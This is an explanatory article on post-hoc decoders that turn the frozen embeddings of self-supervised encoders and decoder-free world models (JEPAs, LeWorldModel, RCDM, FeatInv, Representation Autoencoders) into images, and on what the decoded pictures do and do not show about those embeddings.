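# Post-hoc generative decoders: picturing what self-supervised and decoder-free models represent

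## What a decoder-free model is, and why a decoder is added afterwards

A post-hoc decoder is a neural network that turns the internal vectors of another, already trained network into pictures or text. Researchers train such decoders because many current models of images, video and environments compute vectors that people cannot read, and are not trained to turn them into anything people can look at.

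The network that computes the vectors is an encoder. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a video frame, and returns a list of numbers, or a grid of such lists, which researchers call an embedding. For example, in *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder on frames from simulated navigation and robot tasks. It turns each frame of 224 × 224 colour pixels into 192 numbers. At eight bits per colour value, the frame takes up about 1.2 million bits, while 192 numbers of 32 bits each take up 6,144. There are vastly more possible frames than possible embeddings, so many frames must share an embedding. This may do no harm, since the frames of a simple game vary in only a few ways, but it means that nobody can run the encoder backwards and get a unique frame.

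Training is a second reason why different images end up with nearly the same vector. Self-supervised learning uses a training task made from the data itself, without human labels. One common task takes two copies of the same photograph, cropped and recoloured differently, and trains the encoder to give both the same embedding. To the extent that the encoder succeeds, the embedding no longer records the crop or the colour. Developers usually add a small network (the projector) on top of the main network (the backbone), apply the training loss to the projector's output, and discard the projector after training. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) found in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* that the projector's output had lost most of the altered properties, but the backbone's output still carried the scale of objects and the colours of the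 background.

### Models with a decoder and models without one

The older way to learn embeddings is to train an encoder and a decoder together. In an autoencoder, the encoder compresses an image, the decoder rebuilds it, and the difference between the original and the copy is used to correct both. Dreamer, a family of agents that learn by trial and error, applies this idea to a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after an action. Dreamer's world model represents the current situation as a vector, the latent state s, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the current frame o from it. The training loss in DreamerV3 therefore includes the term −log p(o | s), which is large when the decoder gives the true frame a low probability. Other terms train the model to predict rewards and the next latent state. Because the reconstruction term also corrects the encoder, the encoder is trained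 to fit everything visible in the frame into s, which has limited capacity.

A decoder-free model has no such term. Joint-embedding predictive models, or JEPAs, still learn by filling in what is missing, but they fill it in as embeddings and not as pixels. Researchers at Meta AI and three partner institutions described the version for still images, I-JEPA, in *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023). A target encoder processes the whole image and returns one embedding for each small patch. The training procedure picks, typically, four blocks of these patch embeddings as targets, each covering 15 to 20 per cent of the image. A context encoder receives a large part of the same image with the target regions cut out. A third network, the predictor, takes the context encoder's output plus markers for the missing positions and computes a guess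 at the missing embeddings. The loss is

L = (1/M) Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖ŝⱼ − sⱼ‖²

where M is the number of target blocks, j runs over the patches in block i, sⱼ is the target embedding of patch j and ŝⱼ is the predictor's guess. No pixel appears in it.

This loss is at its minimum if both encoders return the same constant vector for every image. Every prediction is then perfect, but the embeddings contain no information about the images, a failure known as collapse. I-JEPA avoids collapse by setting the target encoder's weights to a slow-moving average of the context encoder's weights instead of training them directly. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method for video, but with absolute instead of squared differences in the loss. LeWorldModel has a single encoder, and its predictor computes the next frame's embedding from the current embedding and an action. A second loss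 term prevents the embeddings from all being the same by pushing their overall distribution towards a Gaussian (bell-shaped) one.

Value-equivalent models come from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. MuZero, which plays board and video games, and TD-MPC, which controls simulated bodies, each contain a world model trained to predict rewards and values (and, in MuZero, policies, meaning choices of action) rather than observations. If two situations lead to the same rewards and require the same actions, such a model can give them the same latent state without doing worse on its training objective, however different they look.

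Assran and colleagues argue against reconstruction because some details are impossible to predict, such as the position of each blade of grass in a field, and a model trained to predict pixels must try to predict them anyway. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) add in *R2-Dreamer* that pixel error counts every pixel equally, so a large background outweighs a small ball on which the whole task depends. They replaced DreamerV3's image decoder and its loss with a loss that aligns the latent state with the embedding of the current frame. The new agent did about as well as DreamerV3 on 20 standard control tasks, and much better on five tasks in which the team had shrunk the important objects, in one case to a twelfth of their size. It also trained faster, taking 4.4 hours for a million steps, compared with 7.0 for the team's own reimplementation of Dreamer and 6.6 for the original code. The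 team designed the five shrunken tasks themselves, and the tasks target exactly the fault they blame on reconstruction, so the results are good evidence that the fault exists but weaker evidence that it often matters.

Without a decoder, no one can see directly what the model represents. Researchers can train probes, small networks that read off one chosen quantity from an embedding, such as an object's position. Maes and colleagues did this for a simulated robot arm moving a cube. A probe recovered the cube's position almost perfectly (correlation 0.999), but the gripper's rotation hardly at all (0.21). They also decoded the model's predictions into pictures, which kept the scene's layout and the cube's movement but lost the gripper's orientation. The two methods' agreement is reassuring, but a probe covers only one chosen quantity, whereas a picture shows the whole scene, including things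 nobody thought to probe for.

### The post-hoc recipe

The procedure is short. Call the trained encoder f.

1. Freeze f, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run f over a dataset of images x and keep the pairs (z, x), where z = f(x).
3. Train a decoder D to produce x from z, for instance by minimising the pixel error ‖D(z) − x‖², and let no gradient (the correction signal of training) reach f.
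4. Apply D to new latents: embeddings of images outside the training set, or latent states that the model's predictor has computed for a future nobody has photographed.

In LeWorldModel, D is a small transformer with 196 learned query vectors, one for each 16 × 16 patch of the output image. Each query attends to the 192-number embedding through several layers, and a final linear layer turns the result into the pixels of its patch. The team uses D only for diagnosis, and the model plans without it. *H-JEPA* (2026) uses the same design for a model with several levels of latents, whose upper level is meant to keep slow-moving things and drop fast ones, and fits the decoders after training. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) explains that the extra step is needed because JEPA-type models have no generative part of their own. One exception is the world model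 in *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026). Its encoder is mathematically invertible, so running it in reverse turns latents back into images, and the team needed post-hoc decoders only for the two rival models in the comparison.

Because the encoder is frozen, D's pictures are evidence about the original model. If the pixel error could reach the encoder, the encoder would change to make reconstruction easier, and D would illustrate a different model. An experiment by Maes and colleagues suggests that such training can also change behaviour. They trained a second version of LeWorldModel with an added reconstruction loss and tested both versions on Push-T, a task in which the model pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. The version without reconstruction succeeded in 96 per cent of trials and the version with it in 86 per cent. The spreads across training runs (2.8 and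 7.5 points) just overlap, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

A decoder is also specific to one encoder, because the axes of an embedding space have no fixed meaning and a second training run of the same model can arrange the same information quite differently. *Valdi* (2026) therefore trained one decoder for each finished encoder, using images that the agent had collected while running that model. Using these images guards against off-distribution latents, which are unlike any that D was trained on. The pixel loss never constrained D's output for such latents, so a strange picture may mean only that D can't decode them reliably. This problem arises in step 4 of the recipe whenever the latent comes from a predictor instead of f.

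### One vector or a grid of vectors

The amount of information a decoder receives depends heavily on the shape of the embedding. Most of these encoders are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and return a vector for each. Some researchers decode the whole grid of vectors. Others decode a single vector for the entire image, either the average of the patch vectors or the output at an extra position that serves as a summary. LeWorldModel uses the extra position.

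*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trains a decoder to rebuild 256 × 256 images of a robot arm from the frozen features of V-JEPA 2, a 32 × 32 grid of vectors with 1,408 numbers each. The embedding has about 1.4 million numbers and the image has fewer than 200,000 colour values, so the counting argument from the beginning of this section doesn't apply. Anything the embedding lacks is missing because of how training shaped it. The decoder also has little to learn about layout, since each vector in the grid belongs to a known place. With a pooled vector, it has to work out the layout from the numbers alone. A faithful picture from a pooled vector of 192 numbers is therefore much more surprising than an equally faithful one from a grid.

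### One answer or many

A regression decoder returns one fixed output for each embedding. If it is trained on squared pixel error and many images share an embedding, its best output is the average of those images. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) shows this in a toy world containing one triangle. Its training method produces embeddings that keep what the agent's actions control and tend to drop the rest. When the agent could move the triangle but not turn it, the post-hoc decoder drew a blurred blob, the average over all orientations. The decoder drew a sharp triangle at the right angle when the agent could also turn it.

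A generative decoder samples from the images compatible with the embedding. If the embedding omits the triangle's angle, a good decoder would draw a crisp triangle pointing a different way in each sample. The crispness would come from the decoder prior, which is what D has learned about typical images regardless of z. The angle in any single sample would be invented detail.

The usual generative decoder today is a diffusion model. In training, a clean image x is mixed with random noise ε in some proportion t to get a noisy image xₜ, and a network learns to predict the noise from xₜ, t and the embedding z by minimizing the loss ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, z)‖². To produce an image, the decoder starts from pure noise and applies the network many times, conditioned on z, removing a little of the estimated noise at each step. Different starting noise gives a different image for the same z, a property that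 Bordes and colleagues use in their decoder, RCDM.

Four scores recur in this literature:

- PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is the mean squared pixel error on a logarithmic scale, in decibels; ten decibels more means a tenfold smaller error.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and local pattern in small windows of two images, and identical images score 1.
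- LPIPS, learned perceptual image patch similarity, runs two images through a pretrained network and measures how far apart its internal activations are, so lower is better.
- FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the feature statistics of two whole collections of images, and lower is again better.

Of these metrics, only FID does not compare each decoded image with its original, so a decoder that ignored z and generated excellent random photographs could get a very good FID. PSNR does make that comparison, but a decoder that produced blurred averages could still get a respectable score.

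### What the picture is evidence of

Researchers already draw conclusions about models from such pictures. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of why a planner built on LeWorldModel fails, found that both true and predicted latents decoded into recognisable scenes with high SSIM. The researchers inferred that the failures more likely came from planning than from a loss of visual information. Judging that inference requires distinguishing three properties of information: retained (present in z), recoverable (a given decoder can extract it) and used (the model acts on it). LeWorldModel itself shows that information can be retained and recoverable without being used well. In a simple two-room navigation task, probes read the agent's position from its embeddings as accurately as from those of a rival model, PLDM, but LeWorldModel planned worse.

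*LePlanner* (2026) uses a more careful procedure for reading decoded predictions. It puts three rows of images side by side: the real frames, the decoder's reconstructions of those frames from their embeddings, and the decoded predictions. It attributes any gap between the first two rows to the decoder, and only the remaining gap between the second and third to the world model. It also compares each decoder with a baseline that returns the average training image whatever z is. In the two-room task, the decoder's error was 324 times smaller than the baseline's. On fresh Push-T frames it was only 3.7 times smaller, and the paper warns against treating blur in those pictures as a fault of the world model.

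That is sound advice, but it goes too far to attribute the whole first gap to the decoder. The reconstruction of a real frame can be blurred because D is weak or because f discarded the detail, as it did with the angle of the triangle. A sharp reconstruction is also ambiguous, since a strong enough D can supply detail that z never held. Each decoded picture depends on both z and D, and it is difficult to work out which of them produced any particular feature.

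## Sampling many images from one frozen embedding

When several images share an embedding, a decoder that returns only one of them hides the others. Bordes and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with the Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Model (RCDM), a decoder that gives a different image each time it runs on the same embedding. They compared these images to find out what the embedding determined and what it left open. Nearly all the encoders they studied were versions of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. Later teams have applied the decoder and this method of comparing samples to newer models.

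Some older methods needed no trained decoder. They started from a noise image and adjusted its pixels until the encoder f returned the target embedding h. The resulting image matches h but may look like nothing in the real world, because the procedure does not favour natural images. An ordinary diffusion model generates natural-looking images, but they do not depend on h. RCDM is designed to generate images that look natural and also have the embedding h.

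### How RCDM works

Bordes and colleagues started from the Ablated Diffusion Model (ADM), an image generator that Dhariwal and Nichol had published earlier in 2021, and gave it h as an extra input. As in any diffusion model, the network learns to guess the noise in a noisy photograph. At noise level t that photograph is xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε, where ᾱₜ is close to 1 when there is little noise and close to 0 when there is a lot. With h = f(x) from the frozen encoder, the loss for the decoder's weights θ is

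L(θ) = E ‖ε_θ(xₜ, t, h) − ε‖²

Squared error makes a regression decoder blur, but it does no such harm here. Many combinations of image and noise could have produced a given xₜ, and the best guess under this loss is the average noise over all of them, E[ε | xₜ, h]. Up to a factor, this average is the direction in which noisy images become less probable given h:

∇ log p(xₜ | h) = −E[ε | xₜ, h] / √(1 − ᾱₜ)

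Each sampling step narrows the set of images that xₜ can still become, so the sampler ends at one of them rather than at their average. If the network has learned the averages correctly, the result is a random draw from p(x | h), the distribution of images given the embedding.

The vector h reaches the network through its normalisation layers. ResNet-50 produces 2,048 numbers per image, and a fully connected layer reduces them to 512. These go to a conditional batch normalisation layer in each block of the network, which replaces ADM's own kind of normalisation. Such a layer rescales every channel a of the network's activations to mean 0 and variance 1, and then stretches and shifts it by amounts that depend on h:

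a′ = γ(h) · (a − μ)/σ + β(h)

The same γ and β apply at every position in the picture, so the embedding can strengthen or weaken a kind of feature everywhere but cannot directly control where something appears. Bordes and colleagues also tried adding h to the signal that carries the noise level t, and saw no difference in results.

RCDM does not use classifier guidance, a technique in which a separate classifier steers the sampler towards a chosen class. Guidance needs labels, and RCDM was meant for models that learn without them. Guidance also needs a classifier that works on the diffusion model's noisy images, which would have meant retraining the encoders, which take a lot of compute to train. Each embedding studied has its own RCDM, so the backbone and the projector of the same model have separate ones.

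A generator conditioned on class labels is trained on many images for each label, whereas RCDM usually has only one image for each h. A decoder that memorised its training images would get a very low loss, and its samples for a training embedding would not vary. To produce varied samples, the decoder has to generalise, learning from images with similar embeddings what can change while h stays fixed. An earlier generator, IC-GAN, addressed this by training each embedding against up to 50 of its nearest neighbours, but its samples then lay further from h. Bordes and colleagues kept the single image and checked for memorisation. The training photographs nearest to RCDM's samples were clearly different images, and vectors halfway between two photographs' embeddings decoded into plausible mixtures of the two.

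### The reading rule

To see what an embedding h encodes, Bordes and colleagues hold it fixed, draw several images from different starting noise, and compare them. h encodes what all the samples share, but not what varies greatly between them. For example, if a dog keeps its pose in seven samples while the background changes from a lawn to a beach to a sofa, h encodes the pose but not the background.

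The rule assumes that the decoder samples fairly from all the images compatible with h, but a decoder can produce too much variety or too little. The rule also depends on the number of samples. If a property has two equally common values, three samples will agree by chance one time in four, and seven samples one time in 64. If nine out of ten comparable photographs share the property, as with grass under a dog, seven samples will all show it by chance almost half the time. The figures in the RCDM paper mostly show three to seven images per condition, with nine in some of the appendix. That is enough to notice large differences between encoders, but too few to establish that an embedding encodes a property that most photographs of its kind share.

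### Checks on the decoder

Bordes and colleagues first had to show that RCDM's images were good enough to interpret. They generated 10,000 images and compared them with 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs. RCDM's FID was 19.0, better than ADM's 26.8 and IC-GAN's 20.8. The comparison with ADM is a little generous to RCDM, because ADM generates from noise alone, while RCDM started with information about a real image. Its embeddings came from random training photographs, with slight Gaussian noise added. IC-GAN scored 21.6 with embeddings drawn in the same way. RCDM matched good generators of 2021, though some of the noisy embeddings produced odd images, such as a two-headed dog.

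FID doesn't measure whether an image fits its embedding, so the team also tested that. They sampled images from the embedding of a validation photograph, passed the samples back through the encoder, and sorted the 50,000 validation photographs by how close their embeddings were to each sample's. A sample had rank 1 if the original photograph was closest. Among the encoders trained with self-supervised methods, the mean rank was 1.00 for Dino and Barlow Twins, 1.01 for SwAV, and 1.16 for SimCLR. It was 5.65 for a ResNet-50 trained on class labels.

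Bordes and colleagues suggest that the gap between SimCLR and the supervised encoder comes from how the encoders arrange images, so it does not have to mean that RCDM works worse on supervised embeddings. Supervised training pulls images of the same class together, so a slight deviation is enough to change the nearest neighbour, whereas self-supervised training pushes different images apart, which makes rank 1 easier to reach. The supervised encoder's mean rank of 5.65 among 50,000 photographs is still very close to 1. A second check compared distances instead of ranks. For one example photograph with Dino and one with SimCLR, the samples' embeddings were closer to the original's than the embedding of any image in the ImageNet training set was.

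Bordes and colleagues found that an RCDM trained on ImageNet did badly at reconstructing colour-coded street maps from their embeddings. These maps came from the Cityscapes dataset and show each kind of object as a flat patch of colour. The team then trained a second RCDM on such maps, using the same frozen Dino encoder, which had been trained only on ImageNet. The new decoder reproduced the maps almost exactly, so the embeddings did contain the information and the first decoder had failed to extract it. The team concluded that users should train or fine-tune RCDM on the kind of images they want to study. The result also means that variation between samples can come from an unsuitable decoder.

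### What the 2021 experiments found

The best-known result compares the backbone with the projector. For a single photograph of an animal, the team drew seven samples from each of eight embeddings, taken from the backbone and projector of four self-supervised models. Samples from the backbone barely varied, and even the animal's pose and size stayed the same. Samples from the projector kept the general subject but changed most of the rest. This agreed with a separate test in which linear classifiers reached 69 to 75 per cent accuracy on the backbone embeddings and only 61 to 65 per cent on the projector's. In the appendix, however, Dino's projector still carried the object's scale, SimCLR's kept some of the background, and that of Barlow Twins, which outputs 8,192 numbers, differed little from its backbone except in its sensitivity to colour. The abstract's claim that projector embeddings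 are invariant to such changes is somewhat stronger than these pictures support.

To study the backbone more closely, the team shifted a test photograph vertically, zoomed in and out, and removed or changed its colour. They then drew three samples from the embedding of each version, using Dino, SimCLR and a supervised encoder. The samples followed the changes in scale and colour, although Dino and SimCLR had been trained to ignore such changes. They did not follow the vertical shift, which is less surprising because ResNet-50 averages over all positions before it outputs its vector.

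Three samples per condition is few, but this design is stronger than the plain reading rule because the same decoder, with the same prior, produces both sets of images. If the samples turn grey when the input does, the difference must have reached the decoder through h. If the samples don't change, that is weaker evidence, because the decoder may not be using a difference that h contains.

A similar experiment compared the encoders under adversarial attack, which changes an image slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The team used the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel a small step in the direction that most favours the wrong answer, here "lion" for a photograph of a dog. With the supervised encoder, RCDM's samples turned into lions even when a person could not see the change in the photograph. With the self-supervised encoders, the samples remained dogs, sometimes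 of another breed, until the attack became visible. So the attack on the supervised network had changed the embedding and not only the final classification. This is thin support for the broader claim that self-supervised embeddings are more robust, because the main demonstration uses one dog and a single-step attack, and stronger attacks existed at the time.

Bordes and colleagues also edited embeddings. They took a photograph of a dog in clothes, found its nearest neighbours in SimCLR's embedding space, and identified the dimensions that were most often non-zero among them. When they set these dimensions to zero and decoded the result, they got pictures of assorted clothes without the dog or background. Only one dog in the neighbourhood wore clothes, so the procedure had removed what the neighbours had in common. When they instead filled the same dimensions with values from another, unclothed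 dog, RCDM generated an image of that dog in clothes. For a different photograph, the same zeroing procedure removed the background and kept the dog.

These pictures suggest that SimCLR stores some contents in separate groups of dimensions. But an embedding with its most common dimensions set to zero is unlike anything the encoder outputs, so RCDM never trained on such vectors. The team calls the procedure a simple heuristic and reports that it works less well for supervised encoders.

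As a baseline, the team decoded an encoder with random weights. A random network still preserves some information about its input, which a decoder can learn to use. RCDM's samples from this encoder show how much comes from the architecture and the decoder without any learning in the encoder. The paper shows samples from the random, supervised and Dino encoders side by side for two images, a dog from ImageNet's validation set and a NASA photograph of the Earth. Two images are a narrow basis for such an important comparison, which would be more useful with many images and a score.

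RCDM also helped diagnose training problems. One model was trained with the VICReg method, with cropping as the only change made to its training images. A linear classifier built on this model scored 95 per cent on the training images but only about 20 per cent on new ones. Samples from the model's embeddings copied the colours of a guitar photograph but not the guitar's shape, which explained the poor score on new images. Another VICReg model went through a similar stage early in normal training. After one epoch (a pass through the training data), the embedding of a parrot decoded into vehicles in the parrot's colours, and recognisable shapes appeared by epoch five.

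### Conditioning on the whole feature map

RCDM gets one vector for the entire image. ResNet-50 computes that vector by averaging a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, one for each region of the image, and this discards most of the layout. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) gave the decoder the whole grid, which for ResNet-50 has about 100,000 numbers instead of 2,048.

They froze MiniSD, a version of the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion for 256 × 256 images, rather than training a diffusion model from scratch. They conditioned it with ControlNet, a method that adds trainable copies of the frozen model's blocks. The copies receive the feature map, and their outputs are added to those of the originals. The weights of the connecting layers start at zero, so at the beginning of training the system behaves exactly like the pretrained model. They first enlarged the 7 × 7 grid to 32 ×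 32 and used a small convolutional network to fit it to MiniSD's internal format. Training took three passes through ImageNet, or 45 to 60 hours on two graphics processors.

The experiment used ResNet-50 and two newer image classifiers, ConvNeXt and SwinV2. For comparison, Neukirch and colleagues trained a second set of decoders on the averaged ("pooled") vector, copied to every position of the grid. They decoded 10,000 validation images, ten from each ImageNet class, and fed the decoded images back into the classifiers.

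| Classifier | Decoder input | Cosine similarity of feature maps | Original's top class in top 5 | Same top class | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | whole map | 0.40 | 87% | 63% | 12.3 |
| ConvNeXt | whole map | 0.61 | 94% | 76% | 7.1 |
| SwinV2 | whole map | 0.57 | 95% | 81% | 11.6 |
| ResNet-50 | pooled | 0.09 | 47% | 22% | 26.4 |
| ConvNeXt | pooled | 0.18 | 42% | 18% | 31.0 |
| SwinV2 | pooled | 0.14 | 47% | 23% | 36.2 |

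The whole feature map is clearly the better input for *FeatInv*, but the poor results from pooled vectors are partly due to its decoder, which was designed for grids. Neukirch and colleagues conclude that pooled vectors are too coarse for many purposes. However, all three classifiers compute the class from the average of the feature map alone, which is the pooled vector, so any image that truly had this vector would get the same prediction. The decoded images got that prediction only about a fifth of the time, so the decoder failed to recover class information that the vector retained. RCDM, which was built for single vectors, did much better from the pooled vector of a supervised ResNet-50, with a mean rank of 5.65 among 50,000 images.

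The same reasoning applies to the rows for whole maps. Neukirch and colleagues also ran each classifier on images decoded from the other two networks' features. ResNet-50 repeated its original top prediction on 77 per cent of images decoded from SwinV2's map, but on only 63 per cent of those decoded from its own map, even though that map fully determines its prediction. The team attributes the weaker ResNet-50 reconstructions mainly to the nature of its feature space. That may be right if it means that a decoder has more difficulty using the features, but the class information cannot have been missing from the map.

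As a baseline for the match rates, the team gave the unmodified MiniSD only a text prompt naming the class, and the classifiers put the right class in their top five for 89 to 93 per cent of the images. Decoding the whole map scores about the same on this measure. Better evidence that the map carries more than the class comes from the similarity of the feature maps, which was 0.40 to 0.61 compared with at most 0.18 for pooled vectors, and from the side-by-side pictures, in which ConvNeXt and SwinV2 reconstructions match the originals down to layout and colour.

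A drawback of using a pretrained generator is that guidance can also shape the images. *FeatInv* always adds the generic text prompt "a high-quality, detailed, and professional image", and the guidance scale controls how strongly that prompt steers the output. Decoders given the whole feature map produced the best images at a scale of 1.75. Pooled decoders needed a scale of 8 and produced no natural-looking images without strong guidance. When the decoder got less from the embedding, more of the image came from the decoder prior. Strong guidance also tends to make samples more alike, which can make the embedding look more informative than it is under the reading rule. RCDM avoids this problem because it uses no guidance.

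### How researchers have used the method since

In what may be the most careful use of RCDM, Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) tested whether self-supervised models memorise individual training photographs, in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* They split ImageNet into three separate parts, using one to train the model under test, another to train a reference model by the same method, and the third to decode both. They cropped a piece of background containing none of the main object from a training photograph and computed its embedding. They then found the images in the third part with the most similar embeddings, averaged these images' backbone vectors, and gave the average to an RCDM trained only on the third part.

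In one example, the background was a patch of water and the decoded image showed a black swan, the subject of the photograph. For a photograph that the model had not seen, the embedding of the water suggested only some kind of water bird. The decoder had never seen the swan photograph, so the difference had to come from the encoder. The reference model makes this comparison systematic by measuring how much could be guessed from typical co-occurrence, such as boats on water. For the VICReg model, the team estimated that at least 10 per cent of the training set was memorised in this sense. The estimate is based on the class labels of neighbouring images, and RCDM's pictures serve as illustration. This is a sensible combination, since a count over thousands of images does not depend on anyone's visual judgement.

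Other teams adopted the reading rule along with the decoder. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* and *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) applied it to their models' predictions for hidden parts of an image or video. In *Missing Target-Relevant Information Prediction with World Model*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used RCDM for a system that searches for images matching a picture plus a written change, such as the same object in origami style. A predictor network computes embeddings for the content that the picture lacks. The team trained an RCDM directly on the predictor's averaged output, and the requested changes appeared in the samples. These are a few chosen examples, but they show that the written instruction reached the predicted embedding in these cases, which the search scores alone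 do not establish.

*Towards Controllable Image Generation through Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the name RCDM for models trained on Dino embeddings of churches and celebrity faces. Their purpose is to control what an image generator produces, whereas Bordes and colleagues made images to learn about the embedding.

Whereas RCDM holds the embedding fixed and varies the noise, a newer group of methods holds the noise fixed and edits the embedding, so that any difference between two images comes from the edit. Using *FeatInv*, Neukirch and colleagues reduced one component of the feature map to a quarter of its strength, decoded the original and edited maps from the same five random seeds, and marked the pixels that changed. Strengthening components worked less well, and they suspect that the enlarged values fell outside the decoder's training data.

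In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion decoders on frozen encoders with the same noise-prediction loss as RCDM. They trace the idea to unCLIP, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, which decodes embeddings from the image-and-text model CLIP. RCDM had appeared a few months earlier, with other encoders. To edit a photograph, they first find the noise from which the decoder would reproduce it. This noise carries what the embedding doesn't determine, such as pose and texture. They then shift the embedding along one direction, staying within the range found in real images, and decode it with the same noise to get the same photograph with one property changed.

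They used this to find out which properties a classifier relies on. For a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, they looked for edits that changed its decision. An edit counted only if the decoded image changed the real classifier's decision and re-encoding the image confirmed that the intended component had moved in the intended direction. One direction corresponded to a central view down a receding railway track. Edits along it changed the decision in 40 verified cases, although the track is not part of either kind of car. Retraining the classifier's final layer against this shortcut raised its average accuracy across the combinations of car type and track from 96.4 to 97.2 per cent. A person, in this case the first author, still had to judge that the direction was a shortcut. RCDM's samples suggest what an embedding retains, while a verified edit also tests whether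 a classifier uses it.

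## Decoders that return one image for each embedding

RCDM generates a new image each time it runs, but many post-hoc decoders are simpler networks that turn each embedding into one image in a single pass. Assran and colleagues used a regression decoder of this kind to view V-JEPA 2's predictions. DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the features of the image encoder DINOv2, also has a decoder trained to show its predictions as images. One image is enough if the embedding determines everything visible, but when it leaves some details open, the training loss determines which image the decoder outputs.

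### Squared error gives the average image

Let m = E[x | z] be the average of all images x that share the embedding z, weighted by how common they are. For any output y, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[‖x − y‖² | z] = E[‖x − m‖² | z] + ‖m − y‖²

The decoder cannot affect the first part, and the second is zero only when y = m. A decoder trained to the optimum therefore returns the average, which may be an image that could never occur.

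In a simple example, a scene has two places, left and right, and one white ball on a black background. The ball is equally likely to be in either place, and the embedding records that there is a ball but not where. Written as two brightness values, the true image is (1, 0) or (0, 1). The regression decoder returns (0.5, 0.5), two balls at half brightness. Its squared error is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 wherever the ball is. A generative decoder returns one ball at full brightness. Half the time the ball is in the correct place and the error is 0, and half the time it is in the wrong place and the error is 1² + 1² = 2. The expected error is therefore 1.0, twice that of the regression decoder, even though every image from the generative decoder could be real.

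The factor of two holds beyond this example. If x′ is drawn from the true distribution of images compatible with z, the expected value of ‖x − x′‖² is exactly twice that of ‖x − m‖². A perfect generative decoder therefore has a PSNR about three decibels lower than a perfect regression decoder given the same embedding, so ranking the two kinds by PSNR favours blurry images.

Some developers use the absolute difference (L1) instead of the square, which makes the best output the median of each pixel rather than its mean. If the ball is on the left 60 per cent of the time and on the right otherwise, the decoder paints a full ball on the left and nothing on the right. If the ball is equally likely to be in any of three places, each place is black two times out of three, so the decoder paints no ball, even though the embedding records that there is one.

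Averaging can also happen before the decoder runs. Boduljak, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *VFMF*, studied models that predict the DINO features of future video frames. A predictor trained on squared error approximates the average of all plausible future features, and its predictions get smoother when it sees fewer past frames. Decoding such a prediction can therefore give a blurred picture even if the decoder is excellent. The team built a predictor that samples futures instead, and tested it on driving videos, scoring both the average of 32 samples and the best single sample. The average sometimes scored better, which they attributed to having only one true future to compare with. As in the ball example, an average is a safer guess than a single sample.

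### What LPIPS and adversarial losses add

Developers who want sharp pictures usually add two more terms to the pixel loss. The first is LPIPS, the distance between a pretrained network's activations for the original and decoded images. Blur changes these activations a great deal, more than a slight rearrangement of the same texture does. If the embedding records a lawn but not the position of each blade of grass, the best output under squared error is a smooth green area, while LPIPS favors drawing the grass with every blade in a made-up position.

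The second term is an adversarial loss. Developers train another network, the discriminator, to tell decoded images from real ones, and the decoder's loss falls when the discriminator classifies its output as real. In its usual form, this term depends on whether the image looks real, not on whether it matches the original.

A discriminator would soon learn to reject two half-bright balls, because no real image contains them. But a decoder with no random input has to draw the ball in the same place, say the left, every time it decodes this embedding. Its expected squared error is then 1.0, as high as the generative decoder's. Because the ball is sharp and always in the same place, a viewer cannot tell whether the embedding records its position.

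The perceptual and adversarial terms both bring back a decoder prior. The LPIPS network and the discriminator have learned from real photographs what images look like, and their gradients shape whatever the embedding doesn't determine. A regression decoder has a prior too, since the average depends on which images are common, but what it fills in tends to be visibly blurred. With RCDM, invented detail can be recognized because it changes from sample to sample. A single-output decoder with an adversarial loss provides neither blur nor variation between samples as a sign that detail was invented.

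### Representation Autoencoders

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained the best-known decoders with this mixture of losses in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, to generate images rather than to interpret encoders. Generators such as Stable Diffusion produce compressed codes, which the decoder half of an autoencoder turns into pixels. Zheng and colleagues replaced the autoencoder's encoder with a frozen, general-purpose one and trained a new decoder for it, so their decoder is post-hoc in the sense used here.

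For a 256 × 256 image, the frozen encoder returns 256 patch tokens, one vector for each small square of the image. The decoder is a vision transformer that maps each token back to a square of pixels. Its loss is

L = ω_L · LPIPS(x̂, x) + L1(x̂, x) + ω_G · λ · GAN(x̂, x)

where x̂ is the decoded image, GAN is the adversarial term and the other symbols are weights. The team measured quality by reconstruction FID: they decoded the embeddings of the ImageNet validation photographs and compared the resulting collection with the originals. They also trained a linear classifier on each encoder's output, to see how well it separates ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

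| Encoder | What it learned from | Reconstruction FID | Linear classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-B | filling in hidden patches as pixels | 0.16 | 68.0% |
| DINOv2-B | matching embeddings, no labels or text | 0.49 | 84.5% |
| SigLIP2-B | mainly matching images with text | 0.53 | 79.1% |
| SD-VAE (Stable Diffusion's autoencoder) | reconstructing images | 0.62 | 8.0% |

All three frozen encoders score better than SD-VAE, an autoencoder trained for reconstruction, which counts against the common assumption that encoders trained for meaning discard the details needed to rebuild a picture. MAE's lead is no surprise, because it was trained to produce pixels. But SD-VAE is at a disadvantage, because it compresses the image into 32 × 32 × 4 = 4,096 numbers, while the frozen encoders produce 256 tokens of 768 numbers each. That makes 196,608 numbers, as many as the image has colour values.

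These results are for patch tokens. A single 768-number vector for the whole image would give the decoder 256 times fewer numbers and no ready-made spatial layout. So Zheng and colleagues' scores don't show that a world model with one summary vector per frame retains a similar amount of information.

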